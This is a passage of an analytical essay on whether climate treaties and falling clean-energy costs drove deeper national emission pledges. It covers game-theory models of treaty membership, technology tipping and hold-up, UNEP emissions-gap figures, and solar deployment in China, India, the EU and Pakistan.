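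One explanation for the Paris Agreement's large membership, which Barrett gives, is that a treaty can attract every state if it requires smaller cuts from each. Harstad reaches a similar result by assuming that states write their own pledges and give other members' benefits some weight, but less than their own. If that weight is one quarter, up to nine of the ten states will join. Each then cuts two tonnes more than it would alone, as each member of the three-state treaty does, so the total extra cut rises from 6 tonnes to 18. A modest treaty can therefore achieve more than an ambitious one, though only a fifth of the 90 extra tonnes that full cooperation would bring. This advantage shrinks if many states would have joined the ambitious treaty anyway, or if few others are left to recruit.

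States may also look further ahead than Barrett's model allows. A government might stay in a treaty because it expects its exit to prompt others to leave. According to Harstad, such foresight can make treaties of five, eight or thirteen members stable, not only treaties of three.

### When each adopter makes the next one's decision easier

Limits on emissions attract few members. Barrett (2006), in *Climate Treaties and "Breakthrough" Technologies*, concluded that agreements to develop and adopt new technologies would generally do no better, because states can free-ride on one another's adoption of a clean technology just as they do on other emissions cuts. His exception was technologies with increasing returns, which become cheaper or more useful to each adopter as others adopt them. Narita and Wagner (2011), in *Expectation-Driven Climate Treaties with Breakthrough Technologies*, give examples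 including hydrogen cars, which need a network of fuel suppliers, and carbon capture plants that share pipelines.

In the ten-state game, suppose each adopter pays $60 − $6n, where n is the number of adopters including itself. A state that adopts alone pays $54 to avoid $10 of damage. If seven others have adopted, it would pay $12, which is still slightly too much. The tipping point is eight other adopters, because the next state would then pay only $6 and gain by joining. The last state pays nothing. The game has two stable outcomes, one where nobody adopts and one where everybody does, since in both cases no state would gain by changing its decision alone.

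Increasing returns change the problem from free riding to coordination. With a constant cost of $60, a state would rather stay out even if it were certain that all the others would cut. When the returns to adopting a technology rise as more states adopt it, a state that expects the others to adopt wants to adopt too. A more expensive technology with increasing returns may therefore spread further than a cheaper one without them.

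A treaty can still stall before it reaches the tipping point. Four states would gain by adopting together, since each would pay $36 and receive $40. But a fifth state would then gain $20 by joining and $40 by staying out. The treaty could avoid this by taking effect only after nine states have ratified it, so that no state pays the high cost of adopting early. *Getting to Zero*, a set of lecture slides by Barrett, proposes technology agreements for several industries that might tip, including aviation, shipping, aluminium and steel. Ships that burn ammonia, for example, are of little use until enough ports supply it.

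Narita and Wagner object that states don't all decide at once. In their model, some can adopt early and the rest can only follow later. Suppose three of the ten must go first and cannot reverse their decision. Each pays $42 and receives $30, a loss of $12. In the next round, each early adopter gains $100 if the other seven follow and loses another $12 if none do. Ignoring discounting, the early adopters should go ahead only if they see at least a 21% chance that the others will follow. The same technology at the same price could therefore spread everywhere or nowhere, depending on what governments expect.

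Even a shallow pledge might help here. Narita and Wagner suggest that a visible commitment, such as a long-term emission target, could raise other states' expectations. In their two-stage model, the followers need to make the commitment because the early adopters need reassurance. A developing country's promise to cut emissions later could encourage a rich country to spend money now. But the promise would have to be believable, and the model does not show that such pledges are.

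Groups also struggle to coordinate in laboratory experiments. In *Tipping Versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2017) let groups of players choose between an ordinary free-rider game and one with a tipping point. Players could earn more in the free-rider game if everyone cooperated, but each had an incentive not to. Many groups kept choosing the free-rider game and did worse than those that eventually chose the tipping game. Governments may likewise keep negotiating ambitious emission limits when a less ambitious technology standard would achieve more.

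### Paying for the research

In a reply to Barrett's 2006 paper, Michael Hoel and Aart de Zeeuw argued that a technology treaty can succeed without increasing returns, once the research phase is taken into account. In Barrett's summary, they showed that cooperation on research can increase total emissions cuts by making a new technology cheaper to adopt.

The ten-state game can illustrate their point. Suppose a $300 research programme would lower the cost of an emissions cut from $60 to $9. All ten states would then cut out of self-interest, and each would gain $91 before research costs. Four states would together gain $364, which is more than the programme costs, but three would gain only $273. A research treaty with four members is therefore stable, because each member pays $75, comes out $16 ahead, and knows the programme would collapse if it left. The other six states also cut their emissions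 but pay nothing for the research.

States can still free ride in this example, but only on the research bill, so free riding does much less damage. The example depends on the new cost being below $10. If the same $300 lowered the cost only to $12, no state would cut on its own, and the states would need a further agreement. The example also counts the benefits of only one round. If they lasted four rounds, one state would gain enough to pay the whole bill, though each might wait in the hope that another would pay.

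Solar power fits Hoel and de Zeeuw's argument better than Barrett's tipping game. Its costs would not have risen again if the early buyers had stopped buying, and a state choosing solar power today doesn't need to trust others to do the same. But somebody had to buy the expensive early panels. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling of total production, a fall from $60 to $10 takes about eight doublings, or around 260 times the initial quantity. German electricity customers paid a large part of the early cost of solar power, although no treaty required them to.

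### Who benefits from one state's solar farm

In the ten-state game, a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage however much is already in the air. Harstad assumes instead that each extra tonne does more damage than the last. This gives states a new way to take advantage of one another. When one state builds clean energy and emits less, a further tonne does less damage, so the other states have less reason to cut their own emissions, and they emit more.

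In Harstad's one-period model, other states can offset almost half of the emissions cut that one state makes by adding clean energy. This happens, for example, with ten states if the damage from an extra tonne rises one-tenth as steeply as the value of an extra unit of energy falls when a state consumes more. If one state adds a unit of clean energy, its own emissions fall by 0.95 units, but the other nine increase theirs by 0.05 each, or 0.45 in total. The builder pays the whole cost, while the other states share in the benefit by using more energy. Harstad therefore describes private windmills as public goods, even if no state learns anything from another's technology. If knowledge also spreads, the builder keeps even less of the benefit.

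States expect this and build too little. Harstad's equations imply that the shortfall, compared with what would be best for all of them, is proportional to the cost of clean capacity. Cheaper clean energy therefore reduces the harm from free riding on investment, even without an agreement. The calculation assumes identical states and a constant cost per unit of capacity. It also assumes that states respond only to the existing amounts of pollution and technology, so no state rewards or punishes past behaviour.

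### Why states may build less before talks

An approaching negotiation can discourage investment further. Suppose the talks will end in a deal that leaves every state with 100 units of energy. The deal will allow a state that has built 40 units of clean capacity to produce 60 from fossil fuels, and a state that has built only 10 to produce 90. The first state paid for 30 more units of clean capacity and ends up with the same amount of energy. This is the hold-up problem, in which states invest too little before a negotiation because they expect cheap abatement to lead to a tougher target.

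In Harstad's model, states that expect a short-term deal build even less clean energy than they would if no talks were planned. This is partly because a state that expects others to cut emissions has less need to prepare for a worse climate problem. If clean technology is expensive and long-lasting, and many states take part, the lost investment can outweigh the benefit of the emission limits, leaving all of them worse off than without negotiations. This is less likely when the technology is cheap, so the fall in solar costs since 2010 should have reduced the risk of climate talks doing this kind of harm.

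There is little evidence that hold-up affects real negotiations. Harstad cites a *New York Times* report from 2008 in which leaders seeking concessions argued that countries like Denmark had an advantage because they already relied more on renewable energy. The model predicts this argument, but the report doesn't show that any country delayed a wind farm to improve its bargaining position.

The hold-up problem also takes a different form under the Paris Agreement, because no state can impose a target on another, but each state's new pledge is supposed to go beyond its last one. A government that expects solar power to get cheaper may pledge less than it plans to deliver, so that it can raise its pledge five years later. If so, the hold-up problem would reduce what governments pledge more than what they build.

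A longer agreement can protect investors, because a state that builds clean energy keeps the benefit until its emission limit expires. But governments must then set limits far in advance, knowing little about future costs. A limit for 2030 negotiated in 2010 would have been based on solar power at $410 per megawatt-hour. For short agreements, Harstad proposes tighter limits than would otherwise be best, since a state with a small allowance must build more clean energy to meet its needs.

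The hold-up problem may even help to attract members. In a model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, members prefer a long agreement when everyone they expected has joined. If one state stays out, they may sign a short agreement and wait for it to join. The state that stayed out suffers too, because the members invest less in the meantime. The threat of a short agreement can support treaties with many more than three members.

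The number of members depends on the cost of clean investment relative to the cost of using less energy. With a discount factor of 0.9, Harstad's formulas allow at most four members if the ratio is 2, but twenty-one if it is 1. So in this model, a cheaper substitute does make a larger treaty possible. But this result depends on the order of decisions. When Thomas Eichner and Gilbert Kollenbach changed that order so that short agreements no longer caused hold-up, the treaties became small again.

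### Building more to make a promise believable

Clean investment can help states keep an agreement once they have made it. Harstad, Lancia and Russo (2015), in *Compliance Technology and Self-Enforcing Agreements*, studied a repeated game in which states invest in technology and then decide how much to emit. If governments are too impatient to keep the ideal agreement, the best one they can sustain requires more green investment than would otherwise make economic sense, because clean energy weakens the temptation to cheat.

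In the earlier example of ten states with a cost of $60, the discount factor of 0.5 was slightly below the 0.56 needed for cooperation. Suppose each state must now spend $20 on clean capacity at the start of every round, which makes the later cut $16 cheaper. The total cost rises to $64, so $4 is wasted, but once the $20 is spent, the cut itself costs only $44. A state that complies then gains $56 in this round and $36 in every later one, for a present value of $92. A state that cheats gains $90, so the agreement holds. It leaves each state $36 better off per round, even after the wasted $4.

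Harstad and colleagues conclude that the most reluctant states should invest the most in clean capacity. Suppose a cut costs $40, and each tonne emitted does $5 of damage to one reluctant state and $10 to each of the others. The reluctant state needs a discount factor of at least 0.78 to keep its promise, while the others need 0.33. The easier terms that negotiators would normally offer might persuade it to join, but it could still be tempted to cheat. Extra clean capacity reduces that temptation. By the same reasoning, the agreement should limit investment in fossil-fuel extraction equipment. It should also limit spending on adaptation to a warmer climate, because a well-protected state has less to lose if cooperation collapses.

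These results assume that states can observe one another's investment and respond to it. Harstad and colleagues found that extra green investment also helped when monitoring was imperfect, because it allowed shorter punishments. Their basic model has only two levels of emissions, high and low.

When emissions can vary continuously, a very cheap substitute can make the ideal agreement harder to sustain than a moderately cheap one does. Harstad gives the minimum discount factor states need to sustain it, which again depends on the cost of clean investment relative to the cost of using less energy. The minimum is 0.4 when this ratio is 2 and 0.25 when it is 0.5, but it rises back to 0.4 when the ratio falls to 0.2.

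The reason is that cheap technology makes the ideal agreement rely mainly on investment, so states are tempted to cheat by not building. The other states can't easily punish them by burning more fossil fuel. They have already built so much clean energy that they would gain little from doing so, and the threat isn't credible. The best agreement that impatient states can sustain then requires them to build less clean energy than they would choose to, given their emissions. The ten-state game leaves this out because each state has only one tonne to cut, whereas in Harstad's model the ideal agreement requires more investment as the technology gets cheaper.

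UN climate agreements set or record emission targets and leave each government to decide what to build, so they don't use investment in this way. Harstad notes that the 2010 Cancun Agreement stated that technology needs "must be nationally determined".

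## Did states pledge deeper cuts as clean energy became cheaper?

The largest emitters have pledged progressively deeper cuts since the Copenhagen accord of 2009. But the biggest increases came in 2020 and 2021, and the latest round added little even though solar power and batteries had become cheaper still. The table gives the main targets of three large emitters, with American cuts measured from 2005 levels and European Union cuts from 1990 levels.

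| | 2009–10 | 2015 | 2020–21 | 2024–25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | CO₂ per unit of GDP 40–45% below 2005 by 2020 | 60–65% below by 2030 | More than 65% below by 2030 | All greenhouse gases 7–10% below their peak by 2035 |
| United States | About 17% by 2020 | 26–28% by 2025 | 50–52% by 2030 | 61–66% by 2035, since abandoned |
| European Union | 20% by 2020 | At least 40% by 2030 | At least 55% by 2030 | 66–72.5% by 2035 |

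A bigger percentage doesn't always mean a faster cut, because states also changed their target years. The EU's 2020 revision is the easiest to interpret because it kept the target year at 2030 and raised the cut from 40% to 55%. China barely changed its 2030 target for emissions per unit of GDP in the same round. The American targets implied cuts of about 2 percentage points a year from 2020 to 2025, nearly 5 points a year from 2025 to 2030, and about 2.5 points a year after that.

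American climate pledges have followed elections, and falling prices can't explain them. Donald Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, Joe Biden brought it back in 2021, and it left again under Trump in January 2026, when solar power was far cheaper than when the country first made a Paris pledge.

China's early targets limited emissions only relative to the size of its economy, as India's do. If an economy doubles while emissions per unit of output fall by 45%, total emissions still rise by 10%. In 2022, India raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions per unit of output from 33–35% to 45%, and its total emissions are still growing.

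China's 2035 target is its first for a cut in total emissions. The Nation Thailand's *UN warns world failing to curb global warming* (2025) describes it as a cut of at least 7%, which analysts considered easy to achieve. The cut is measured from peak emissions, but the pledge doesn't set a level for the peak. A 7% cut would leave 13 billion tonnes if emissions peak at 14 billion, and almost 14 billion if they peak at 15 billion.

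The same pledge includes 3,600 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2035. China had about 1,400 GW at the end of 2024, so it must add around 200 GW a year. It added about 360 GW in 2024. China could therefore slow its construction considerably and still meet this target.

### What the pledges add up to

The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) publishes an Emissions Gap Report each year. It estimates how much the world will warm by 2100 if governments continue their current policies, and how much if they also meet their pledges. The last three editions gave these figures:

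| Edition | Current policies | All pledges met |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.6–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6°C |

New pledges explain very little of the drop of about 0.3°C in expected warming reported in the 2025 edition. UNEP attributed 0.1°C of the drop to changes in its methods and expected the American departure to cancel another 0.1°C, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025).

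In October 2026, projected warming under states' pledges rose back to 2.6°C. *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes UNEP blaming the rise on the American departure and on revised estimates of past emissions. By then most large emitters had set targets for 2035, and the projection was at the bottom of the 2024 range.

UNEP expects warming of about 2.1°C if states also meet their promises to reach net zero, which means removing as much greenhouse gas as they emit. Most of those promises are due around the middle of the century, long after today's governments will have left office.

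UNEP also changed its standard for judging the pledges. Earlier editions compared them with a path that would keep warming to 1.5°C or exceed it by less than 0.1°C, which UNEP now considers impossible. The new path lets warming peak at 1.7–1.8°C, then returns it to 1.5°C by 2100 by removing carbon dioxide on a large scale. The 2035 gap between the pledges and the necessary emissions is 16 billion tonnes under this path and would have been 25 billion under the old one, according to the executive summary reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026). The change of standard therefore reduced the gap by 9 billion tonnes without any government pledging deeper cuts.

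To follow the new path, the world must cut emissions by 45% between 2025 and 2035. The Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026) reports that emissions will fall by 11–15% if states fully carry out their pledges. That is also less than the 24% cut required by UNEP's easier path, which keeps warming below 2°C.

The previous edition, *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025), called for a 55% cut by 2035, but from 2019 levels. Although smaller, the new figure of 45% requires emissions to fall faster, by an average of 5.7% a year, compared with 5.0% a year for the old path when it began in 2019.

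The UNFCCC adds up the pledges separately and gets much worse results. It expects them to reduce emissions by 6% between 2019 and 2035, or 9% if states also meet the targets they made conditional, usually on foreign aid. According to Geo News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed* (2026), scientists say a 60% cut from 2019 is needed to limit warming to 1.5°C. The pledges therefore amount to about a tenth of the needed cut on the UNFCCC's figures and a quarter to a third on UNEP's. Much of the difference comes from the base year and the choice of path. Emissions were higher in 2025 than in 2019, so a cut that starts from 2025 looks larger.

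A year earlier the UNFCCC had estimated a 10% cut, but that figure included the United States and relied on modelling for the many countries that had not yet submitted a pledge. The Tribune's *Climate pledges put world off track* (2026) reports that the new count covers 127 pledges from 154 parties. The fall from 10% to 6% therefore doesn't mean that the remaining states weakened their promises.

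### How abandoning a pledge narrowed the gap

UNEP also measures an implementation gap, the difference between the emissions states have pledged and those their current policies will produce. This gap narrowed in 2026, mainly because UNEP removed the American pledge from its calculations.

Suppose the United States had pledged to emit 3 billion tonnes in 2035 but its policies would lead to 5 billion, while all other states had pledged 42 billion and were heading for 47 billion. The implementation gap would be 7 billion tonnes, with 2 billion from the United States and 5 billion from the others. If the United States then abandoned its pledge, UNEP would use 5 billion for both the American pledge and American policy. The gap would fall to 5 billion tonnes, but the world would still emit 52 billion. The pledge total UNEP uses would rise from 45 billion to 47 billion, further from what the temperature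 goal requires.

A state can close the gap between its policies and its pledges by doing more or by promising less. UNEP found that, apart from the American change, governments had made little overall progress in bringing their policies into line with their pledges.

Climate Action Tracker, an independent project that assesses national climate policies, reached a similar view of the latest round of pledges. Its *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.6°C of warming if states meet their 2030 and 2035 targets, the same as a year earlier. The project estimates that removing the American targets adds 0.06–0.07°C. UNEP's estimate of the American effect uses the same data, so their agreement on that point is not independent confirmation.

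Climate Action Tracker counts a national target only when it is stronger than what existing policies will deliver, and otherwise uses the policy forecast. Current policies lead to 2.7°C of warming and the targets to 2.6°C, so the pledges would reduce warming by roughly 0.1°C. Cooperation could be deeper than this suggests, since the Paris Agreement may have prompted some of the current policies. It could also be shallower if states miss their targets.

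The project's warming forecast under current policies was also 2.7°C from 2021 to 2024. If the collapse in solar module prices after 2022 had quickly led governments to promise much deeper cuts, the 2035 targets should have noticeably improved the outlook. But governments also faced other pressures in those years, such as higher interest rates and the American departure, and they might have promised less without cheap solar power.

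### Which states are on track

UNEP expects only six members of the G20, the group of large economies, to meet their unconditional 2030 targets under current policies: China, India, Indonesia, Russia, South Africa and Türkiye. A country can meet its target without being a climate leader. India's emissions are still rising, and Russia set its targets against 1990, just before its heavy industry collapsed.

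Climate scientist Joeri Rogelj (2026) gave a likely explanation in a thread about the new edition, writing that countries on track to meet their targets have typically set targets that allow much higher emissions than current trends would produce. The Nation Thailand likewise described the 2035 pledges of Russia and Türkiye as less ambitious than their existing energy policies. These pledges correspond to the easy pieces in Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's orchestra analogy.

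We would expect this pattern if states were deploying clean energy unilaterally. The EU is an exception, because its targets go further than its current policies are likely to take it. Those targets may lead to deep cuts later, or the EU may miss them.

The best evidence for cooperation is the 2020–21 round of pledges, when many governments raised their targets within about a year of one another. One government's offer may have encouraged the next. But governments would have announced new targets at about the same time even if none of them cared what the others had promised, because the Paris Agreement had asked for new or updated pledges by 2020 and Britain, as host of the 2021 climate conference, was pressing every government to pledge more.

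### One price for everyone

Solar panels became cheaper everywhere at the same time, so a rise in pledges after 2015 could be due to cheaper panels or to anything else that changed worldwide, such as worse heatwaves, youth protests or the treaty's own deadlines. More data on the worldwide trend cannot separate these causes.

Differences between countries could help. The same panel produces more electricity in a sunny country, so a fall in its price matters more there. If cheap solar power raises ambition, sunny countries should have strengthened their pledges more than cloudy ones did as the price fell. A researcher could estimate:

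pledge = country effect + round effect + β × (sunlight × price fall) + error

The country effect covers whatever stays constant within a country, such as its geography, and the round effect covers whatever changes for all countries together. β then measures how much more sunny countries respond to lower prices. For example, if cloudy countries raised their pledged cuts by 10 percentage points between two rounds and sunny ones by 16, the researcher would attribute the extra 6 points to cheaper solar power. That assumes both groups would otherwise have raised their pledges equally. Sunny countries are poorer on average, so an increase in foreign aid between the rounds could also produce the 6-point gap.

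Financing costs also differ between countries, but comparing countries on this basis is less reliable. Lenders charge more where governments are unstable, and unstable governments may write weak climate pledges for other reasons. Comparing countries by fossil wealth has a similar problem. A country with large coal mines may respond less to cheap solar power, but its mining companies would probably have opposed a strong pledge however cheap solar power was.

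Even a clear result would not show whether states had pledged deeper cuts unless the researcher also compared each pledge with a forecast made just before it. Such forecasts have often been poor. Solar capacity has grown seven times faster since 2015 than in the scenarios UNEP used that year, so a pledge that looked ambitious then may have required no cuts beyond those that would have happened anyway.

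Two statistical studies have compared NDCs across countries, though neither was designed to isolate the effect of prices. In *The domestic politics of international climate commitments* (2020), Vegard Tørstad, Håkon Sælen and Live Standal Bøyum examined the first round of NDCs using data on 170 countries. They found that more democratic countries and those more vulnerable to climate change made more ambitious pledges, while countries with larger economies or more income from coal made weaker ones. These factors predicted ambition better than citizens' concern about climate change or the amount of media coverage did.

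Lauri Peterson, Harro van Asselt and colleagues studied the next round of pledges in *What determines climate ambition?* (2023). They ran a regression to find national characteristics associated with stronger NDCs between 2020 and 2022, and did case studies of Brazil and South Africa. Countries with stable, effective institutions and an engaged public tended to make stronger pledges. In both Brazil and South Africa, pressure and support from abroad helped the government strengthen its NDC despite turmoil at home.

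Each study covers a single round, in which every country faced roughly the same world price for panels. Their results suggest that a test of the effect of prices must also account for democracy and coal, because a democracy with little coal might have raised its target even if solar power had stayed expensive.

### Three countries that could have promised more

The most direct evidence comes from researchers who asked officials whether they had taken the lower costs into account. The researchers began by comparing cost forecasts. *Bringing climate policy up to date* (Wachsmuth, Anatolitis and colleagues, 2018) found that newer forecasts of 2030 costs for solar power, wind power and batteries were much lower than those available when states wrote their first NDCs. The forecasts for solar and onshore wind were 52% lower. For every gigawatt of renewable capacity in an NDC, the same investment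 could buy up to 0.9 GW more.

Fraunhofer ISI, a German institute that studies innovation, and the NewClimate Institute, a climate policy think tank, then worked out what this meant for Argentina, Indonesia and Mexico. They calculated how much more solar and wind capacity each government could buy at the new prices with the budget for what it already planned. For example, a government that plans to spend $10 billion on solar farms at $1,000 per kilowatt gets 10 GW. If the price falls to $600, it gets 16.7 GW for the same money. At a fifth of full output, the extra 6.7 GW generates about 11.7 million MWh a year. If that power replaces gas generation that emits 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, the country avoids 4.7 million tonnes (Mt) of emissions a year and can tighten its target by that amount.

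Eckstein, Kurdziel and colleagues (2020), in *Decreasing costs of renewables*, brought the results together:

| | Emission target for 2030 | Fall in forecast solar cost | Renewables planned | Possible at same budget | Extra emissions saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina | 369 Mt, with foreign support | 63–76% | 26% of electricity | 38–43% | 13–19 Mt |
| Indonesia | 2,034 Mt | 21–61% | 70 GW | 85 GW | 15–45 Mt |
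| Mexico | 762 Mt | 73–74% | 37 GW | 52 GW | 14–15 Mt |

Argentina could therefore have lowered its target by about 4–5%, from 369 Mt to between 351 and 356 Mt, according to Fraunhofer ISI's *Decreasing costs of renewables*. Indonesia could have tightened its target by 1–2% and Mexico by about 2%. These changes are small relative to the fall in costs because solar and wind power were only part of each country's plan and electricity is only one source of its emissions. Even if each government had reinvested all its savings, someone looking only at the headline targets could easily have missed the effect of cheaper renewables.

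The results also depend on that assumption about reinvestment, which the NewClimate Institute states. A finance ministry might spend the savings on schools instead. Or a government might invest much more than it saved, since it has good reason to enlarge its solar budget once solar power costs less than gas.

The researchers discussed these figures with people involved in energy planning and climate policy. In Indonesia they spent almost two weeks meeting officials and others, and held a workshop in Jakarta in March 2020. Because of the pandemic, they used online meetings, interviews and webinars for Argentina and Mexico. They asked whether planners knew how far costs had fallen, whether they had used the new figures in energy plans or the next NDC, and who actually decided the targets.

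In Argentina, people considered the lower costs relevant, but the researchers saw no sign that the government had used them to revise its NDC. The environment ministry led climate planning but had little influence over the ministries that ran the economy. The country was in a financial crisis, its transmission lines were weak, and it had abundant gas in the Vaca Muerta shale formation.

Indonesia's pledge under the Paris Agreement (its NDC) was a by-product of existing plans and had no influence on energy policy. PLN, the state power company, was still investing in coal plants. Indonesia measured its cuts against a forecast that assumed unrealistically fast economic growth, which made the target easier to meet. Eckstein and colleagues found no evidence that costs played a role in any of the plans.

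Mexico's energy ministry had run models to find the cheapest mix of power plants, but the government of Andrés Manuel López Obrador planned the power sector according to its political interests. The NDC revision reportedly considered only energy efficiency and largely ignored renewable electricity.

Some obstacles were economic. A solar farm can be cheap while the grid it needs is expensive, and the project may have to borrow at a higher rate than a fossil-fuel plant. Where these problems arose, clean energy cost more than world averages suggested. But many obstacles were political. Jose Ordonez, one of the researchers, said in Fraunhofer ISI's *Falling costs for renewables do not automatically lead to increased climate protection* that fossil-fuel lobby groups often succeeded in blocking renewables.

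In a 2019 survey cited by Eckstein and colleagues, officials named the cost of carrying out climate measures as a central barrier to stronger NDCs. Yet the planners in these three countries hardly used the new cost figures. Either they didn't know how to include them, or expense was a convenient reason for a decision already made on other grounds.

The study's three countries all have large fossil-fuel resources, so they can't represent the world, and coal and gas importers may well have responded more. The study also ended in 2020, before several of the most important decisions. Argentina announced a target of 359 Mt in December 2020 and lowered it to 349 Mt the next year, below the range the researchers had calculated. Mexico kept its target in 2020 but raised its promised cut from 22% to 35% in 2022, under the same president.

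Argentina announced its increases while other governments were making similar announcements, and Mexico presented its new target alongside the American climate envoy. Diplomacy seems to explain both episodes better than lower costs taking effect after a year or two, although cheap solar power may have made the concessions easier. Argentina has since elected a president hostile to climate policy, Javier Milei, and by October 2026 it was one of three G20 members without a 2035 target. Mexico was the only G20 member to have strengthened its 2030 target again in its latest plan.

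Falling costs helped raise the EU's goal for renewable energy. In 2018, the EU increased its 2030 goal from 27% to 32% of energy use, after the European Commission had updated its models with lower wind and solar costs. New governments in Spain and Italy had also begun to support a higher goal, so lower costs may not fully explain the increase. But unlike Indonesia and Mexico, the EU had a process that required officials to consider the new figures.

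### Pledges that lag behind national plans

NDCs can understate how much renewable capacity governments intend to build. The International Energy Agency's *COP28 Tripling Renewable Capacity Pledge* (2024) found that only 14 of 194 NDCs gave an explicit target for total renewable capacity in 2030, and that the commitments in all the NDCs came to about 1,300 GW. It also found that domestic plans, policies and targets in nearly 150 countries contained ambitions of almost 8,000 GW.

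Most of this sixfold difference exists because governments left capacity out of their NDCs, often pledging an economy-wide emission target instead. The EU, for example, has a renewables target in its own law but pledges only an emission cut under the Paris Agreement. Its solar farms still count towards that cut, so leaving them out of the NDC doesn't weaken the pledge.

India's omission is more revealing. At the 2021 climate conference, Prime Minister Narendra Modi announced a goal of 500 GW of non-fossil power capacity by 2030, but the NDC that India submitted the following year left out that goal. It instead promised that non-fossil sources would make up about half of the country's power capacity, which India can achieve with far less than 500 GW if total capacity grows slowly.

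Governments may hold back in this way to leave room for a bigger promise in the next round. They may also fear criticism, or now a court case, if they miss a target. Indonesia's experience suggests a more mundane explanation. The officials who prepared its NDC copied the goal of 23% renewable energy by 2025 from the country's energy plans. When a government writes its NDC this way, cheaper solar power can change the NDC only after it has changed the energy plan.

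## Did states build clean energy to keep their pledges or for reasons of their own?

Energy companies, households and governments added a record 800 GW of renewable power capacity in 2025, according to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems. *Rhodium Climate Outlook 2026* (Mobir, Movalia and colleagues, 2026) puts renewables at 86% of all new power capacity that year. Most builders had reasons that would have applied without the Paris Agreement, such as lower bills, less imported fuel and a share of a growing industry. The European Union is a partial exception. Its climate pledge had already led it to propose a tougher renewables goal before the gas crisis of 2022 gave it a second reason.

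### China and India met their targets early

In December 2020 President Xi Jinping promised that China would have at least 1,200 GW of wind and solar capacity by 2030. China passed that level in July 2024, more than six years early.

The target was low from the start. China had about 534 GW of wind and solar capacity at the end of 2020, so it needed to add about 67 GW a year for ten years. It had added 120 GW in 2020 alone, so it could have slowed construction by more than 40% and still kept its promise. A domestic plan from 2016 was just as cautious. It called for 105 GW of solar power by 2020, and China had that much by the summer of 2017.

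The timing of construction suggests prices mattered more than the pledge. China added about 100 GW of wind and solar in 2021 and 125 GW in 2022, hardly more than before Xi's pledge. Additions then jumped to about 290 GW in 2023, when solar module prices were collapsing. But the pledge may have taken two years to lead to finished projects, since the government announced huge solar and wind farms in the northern deserts only in late 2021.

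Developers also responded sharply to domestic rules. Until 2025, Chinese solar farms could sell their power at a guaranteed price based on the price of coal power. The government ended this guarantee for new projects from 1 June 2025. Developers connected about 93 GW of solar capacity in May and about 14 GW in June. China's pledge under the Paris Agreement did not change between the two months.

Chinese leaders have given several domestic reasons for building clean energy. The country imports more than 70% of its oil, and a 2015 industrial plan listed electric cars and power equipment among ten priority industries. Smog in the big cities had become a political problem by 2013. In *China's coal-fired power share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), published by the state newspaper Global Times, the economist Sun Chuanwang credits China's supply chain with making clean power competitive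 enough to replace coal on a large scale, and also praises the country's self-sufficiency in coal. Chinese companies began building about 95 GW of coal plants in 2024, the most in nearly a decade. That makes sense for a government worried about blackouts and imported fuel, but not for one concerned only with emissions.

India has met its targets early too. In 2015 it pledged that non-fossil sources would make up 40% of its power capacity by 2030, and it reached that share in November 2021. It then pledged 50% by 2030 and got there in June 2025.

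Over the same period, India missed a tougher domestic goal. The government wanted 175 GW of renewable capacity, excluding large dams, by the end of 2022, but had only about 120 GW by then. Although this was far short of the domestic goal, the same solar and wind farms helped India meet its international pledge nine years early. That pledge was well below what the government was trying to build, so meeting it early is poor evidence of deep cooperation.

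A share of capacity is also an easy measure to improve. A gigawatt of solar capacity in India generates about a third as much electricity in a year as a gigawatt of coal capacity, and coal still supplies more than two thirds of the country's power. India could therefore meet its target while burning more coal every year.

India began its solar programme in 2010, five years before the Paris conference, in response to power shortages and expensive imported fuel. The government later subsidised factories so that developers would rely less on Chinese panels. Cooperation may also have helped, by providing finance. India made its 2015 pledge on the understanding that it would get cheap loans and technology from abroad, and the World Bank and other public lenders did fund solar projects there. Because a solar farm's cost depends heavily on interest rates, even modest loans may have made some projects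 possible.

### Europe had two reasons to build

Russia supplied about 45% of the EU's gas imports in 2021. After it invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and cut deliveries, European gas prices peaked at more than ten times their usual level. The European Commission responded with REPowerEU, a plan whose stated purpose was to quickly end the EU's dependence on Russian fossil fuels.

Annual solar installations in the EU more than doubled, from about 28 GW in 2021 to about 61 GW in 2023. Much of the new capacity was on roofs, where owners wanted to avoid high electricity bills. The EU's pledge remained a 55% emission cut by 2030 during this period, so a tougher pledge cannot explain the increase. Annual installations stopped growing after gas prices had fallen, with about 65 GW added in both 2024 and 2025.

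In July 2021, before the gas crisis had become severe, the European Commission proposed raising the EU's legal target for renewable energy in 2030 from 32% to 40% of all energy used. The proposal was part of a package of laws to deliver the 55% cut in emissions that the EU had pledged. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Commission proposed 45%, and governments and the European Parliament settled on 42.5% in 2023. The Commission had therefore proposed 8 points of the 10.5-point increase to meet the climate pledge.

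But the 40% goal was only a proposal when Russia invaded Ukraine. Several governments had doubts about its cost and might have weakened it if gas had stayed cheap. Because of the pledge, officials already had a law to put forward, and the crisis made it easier to pass, but neither would necessarily have been enough alone.

### Pakistan's customers built their own supply

Pakistan had no comparable plan. Ember, an energy think tank, found that it imported about 17 GW of solar panels in 2024, twice as much as in 2023. The power plants on Pakistan's national grid have a combined capacity of about 46 GW. Nobody knows exactly how many of the panels are in use, because many owners never registered them. At the end of 2024, the official programme for selling surplus rooftop power covered only about 4 GW.

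Households, farmers and factories bought the panels because grid electricity had become expensive and unreliable. Pakistan had signed contracts to pay for coal and gas plants even when they stood idle. The rupee's fall made those payments and imported fuel more expensive, and the International Monetary Fund, which was lending to the government, insisted that customers cover the cost. The price of grid electricity more than doubled within about three years, just as the price of Chinese panels was falling sharply.

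The government had helped by letting panels in without tax and paying owners for their surplus power. But as customers left, the remaining ones had to cover the payments to idle plants, which raised prices again and gave more people a reason to leave. In 2025 the government put a 10% sales tax on imported panels and moved to cut the price it paid for rooftop power from about 27 rupees per kilowatt hour to 10. These changes suggest that it was not counting on rooftop solar to keep a promise to other states.

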